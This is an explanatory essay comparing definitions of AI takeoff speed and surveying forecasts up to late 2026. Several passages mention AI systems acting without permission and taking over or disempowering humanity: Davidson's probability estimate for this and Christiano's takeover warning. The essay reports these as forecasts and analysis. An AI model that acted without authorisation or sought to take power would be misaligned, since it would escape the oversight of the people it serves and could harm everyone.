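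Davidson's estimate of the length of takeoff is "compute-centric" because his model assumes that AI improves continuously with "effective compute", which combines the computing power used in training with the efficiency of the algorithms. His best guess was that the 100% system would need 10,000 times as much effective compute as the 20% system. He expected effective compute to grow at least fivefold a year during takeoff, and perhaps a hundredfold. Closing the gap would take 5.7 years at the lower rate and two years at the higher one.

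Excluding some kinds of sudden jump, Davidson gave roughly a 15% chance that takeoff would last less than a year and a 60% chance that it would last less than five. His central guess was about three years, with superintelligence less than a year after that unless people chose to go slower. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on takeoff speeds* compares this to skiing down Mount Everest, where the slope is continuous but steep.

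The size of the gap is the weakest part of the estimate. AI might do a fifth of all tasks early because of its advantages in speed and memory, then need much longer for tasks where those advantages don't help. Davidson gave this as his main reason for thinking takeoff could last more than five years.

In his model, a slower takeoff can also finish sooner. If the final system is equally hard to build in both cases, a takeoff that is two years shorter ends about three years later. For example, a six-year takeoff might run from 2030 to 2036, and a four-year takeoff from 2035 to 2039. The longer takeoff ends first because partly capable AI arrives five years earlier and helps with the research.

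Davidson estimated the speed of AI's economic impact separately from the speed at which its abilities would grow. He guessed that if people could keep AI's goals in line with their own, it would take about ten years to go from using AI in 20% of economic tasks to using it in more than 95%, compared with three years for the abilities themselves. If they could not, the impact might come faster than the abilities, because AI systems might suddenly act without anyone's permission. He saw about a 15% chance that AI would become able to disempower humanity while its economic impact was still below $3 trillion a year, which is about 3% of world output, or a year of normal growth. He therefore gave some weight to the kind of future Yudkowsky had described.

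The more recent distinction between an intelligence explosion and an industrial explosion also separates the pace of change in AI software from the pace of change in physical production. An economist and an AI researcher who use these terms can at least tell which process the other means.

### A thousandfold in research, 4% in output

Suppose that in December the world's AI systems can do a thousand times as much AI research as they could in January, while world output has grown 4% over the year. The definitions give these verdicts:

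| Definition | What it times | Was the year fast? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vinge, 1998 | The change brought by superhuman intelligence | Yes, if the AI became superhuman and transformed life |
| Hanson, 1998 | Growth of the world economy | No |
| Yudkowsky, 1998 and 2008 | Self-improvement up to superintelligence | Yes, if the AI got that far |
| Bostrom, 2014 | Human-level AI to superintelligence | Moderate, if the year covered that whole range |
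| Christiano, 2018 | World output | Undecided |
| Davidson, 2023 (abilities) | AI that could do 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could do 100% | Yes, if the year covered that whole range |
| Davidson, 2023 (impact) | AI's actual use in the economy | Probably not |
| Intelligence explosion | Improvement of AI by AI | Yes, if AI did the research behind it |
| Industrial explosion | Growth of automated production | No sign of it yet |

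Most of the conditions in the table arise because research ability covers only some cognitive tasks. If an AI became a thousand times better at designing algorithms but no better at negotiating contracts, Davidson's measure of all cognitive tasks would barely change, though his separate measure for AI research might change a great deal. Hanson's 2008 standard is total capacity, which must double 33 times to go from one person to the whole world. A thousandfold gain would account for ten of those doublings, but only if the AI improved equally at everything else.

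Christiano's test can classify a takeoff only some time after the research breakthrough. If output doubles the following year, the takeoff was fast. If growth first climbs through 8%, 16%, 32% and 64%, it was slow, even though the year of the breakthrough looked exactly the same in both cases. The test works well for settling bets about economic growth, but a government deciding whether to regulate AI research would have to decide before the result was known.

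The thousandfold rise would be more urgent for that government, while the 4% would be more useful to a finance ministry forecasting tax revenue. Both choices would be reasonable, but it would be a mistake to cite the thousandfold rise as proof of an economic explosion, or the 4% as proof that nothing important had happened.

### From assemblers to software

In 1998, nanotechnology was one possible trigger for takeoff. Bostrom thought it could lead to superintelligence, and Yudkowsky's assumptions included a technology, such as nanotechnology, that could quickly produce massive computing power. None of the later definitions of takeoff requires a molecular assembler.

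By 2008 Yudkowsky had moved nanotechnology to a later stage of takeoff. He guessed that an AI would need some years to reach a critical point, and would then have to improve between a hundredfold and a millionfold before it had nanotechnology. In Cotra's description of a fast takeoff, molecular nanotechnology is one of several inventions that a superintelligence might produce within months, weeks or days. Davidson and Hadshar also place atomically precise machines in the last stage of the industrial explosion they describe.

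The change came because AI had improved enormously without assemblers. Uploads became less prominent for a similar reason. Astral Codex Ten notes that Hanson expected the first human-level machines to be copies of brains, which came to look less likely as machine learning advanced much faster than brain scanning.

Once assemblers were no longer the starting point, the physical economy became the slow part of most scenarios. In the 1990s a reader of Drexler could imagine factories multiplying in days while software lagged behind. People now usually imagine software improving in months while factories, mines and power stations take years to build, so someone can expect a very fast takeoff in intelligence and still expect ordinary economic growth for some time afterwards.

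The argument that each improvement helps to produce the next has persisted through all these changes, as has the disagreement between Hanson and Yudkowsky about whether output is worth measuring. Vinge's null also remains. Cotra suspects that many people who worry little about AI expect AGI soon but think it will change the physical world very slowly. Some expect it only to keep the leading economies growing at 2% a year for a while longer, or to add half a percentage point to that rate.

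### Forecasts in late 2026

Cotra proposes measuring takeoff by progress in physical technology, such as batteries, materials and spacecraft. Suppose that in 2028 AI can do all the intellectual work of the scientists and engineers in these fields. She asks how many years of progress, at the old human pace, each calendar year would then bring. On the fast view, AI first improves itself for some months with little visible effect on physical technology, then delivers centuries of progress in months or less. On the slow view, AI's self-improvement also depends on automating physical work such as making chips, but the world still becomes unrecognisable within years.

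Planned Obsolescence's measure avoids some problems with using intelligence or output. People can check whether a battery stores more energy without waiting until everyone has bought one. But a battery that works in a laboratory doesn't yet power anything, so rapid progress on this measure would not guarantee rapid economic growth.

In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel said that earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least the better part of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. The speed of AI's recent progress in mathematics was a major reason for the change.

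If both forecasts come true, roughly one or two years will separate AI that can do the best AI research from AI that can do everyone's expert work. That would be a moderate pace on Bostrom's scale and somewhat quicker than Davidson's central guess, though neither used exactly these milestones. Mathematics is an unusually favourable case because a computer can check a proof. AI researchers can test some of their ideas almost as cleanly, but experts in many other fields cannot, so the 2030 forecast depends more on progress spreading to work that is hard to check.

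Ege Erdil, who had modelled explosive growth with Besiroglu in 2023, was more cautious in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, which Patel published later that month. He gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median estimate for full automation was 2040. The two estimates are consistent because AI could become superhuman at research years before it automates the rest of the world's work.

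In his latest warning, Christiano told an audience in Toronto that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, according to *'Sock puppets'* (Forbes Australia, November 2026). The warning concerns danger more than growth, since a takeover need not raise output at all. But if one came at the end of 2029 and the economy then began to double every year, it would count as a slow takeoff by his 2018 test only if world output had grown by about 25% a year from 2027 to 2029. Current statistics show no sign of such growth, so the takeover he describes would probably be what he used to call a fast takeoff.

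Erdil's median date for full automation, 2040, leaves far more time than that, but it is still only about 14 years after the debate. In 1998, a soft takeoff was supposed to last a century, roughly seven times as long.
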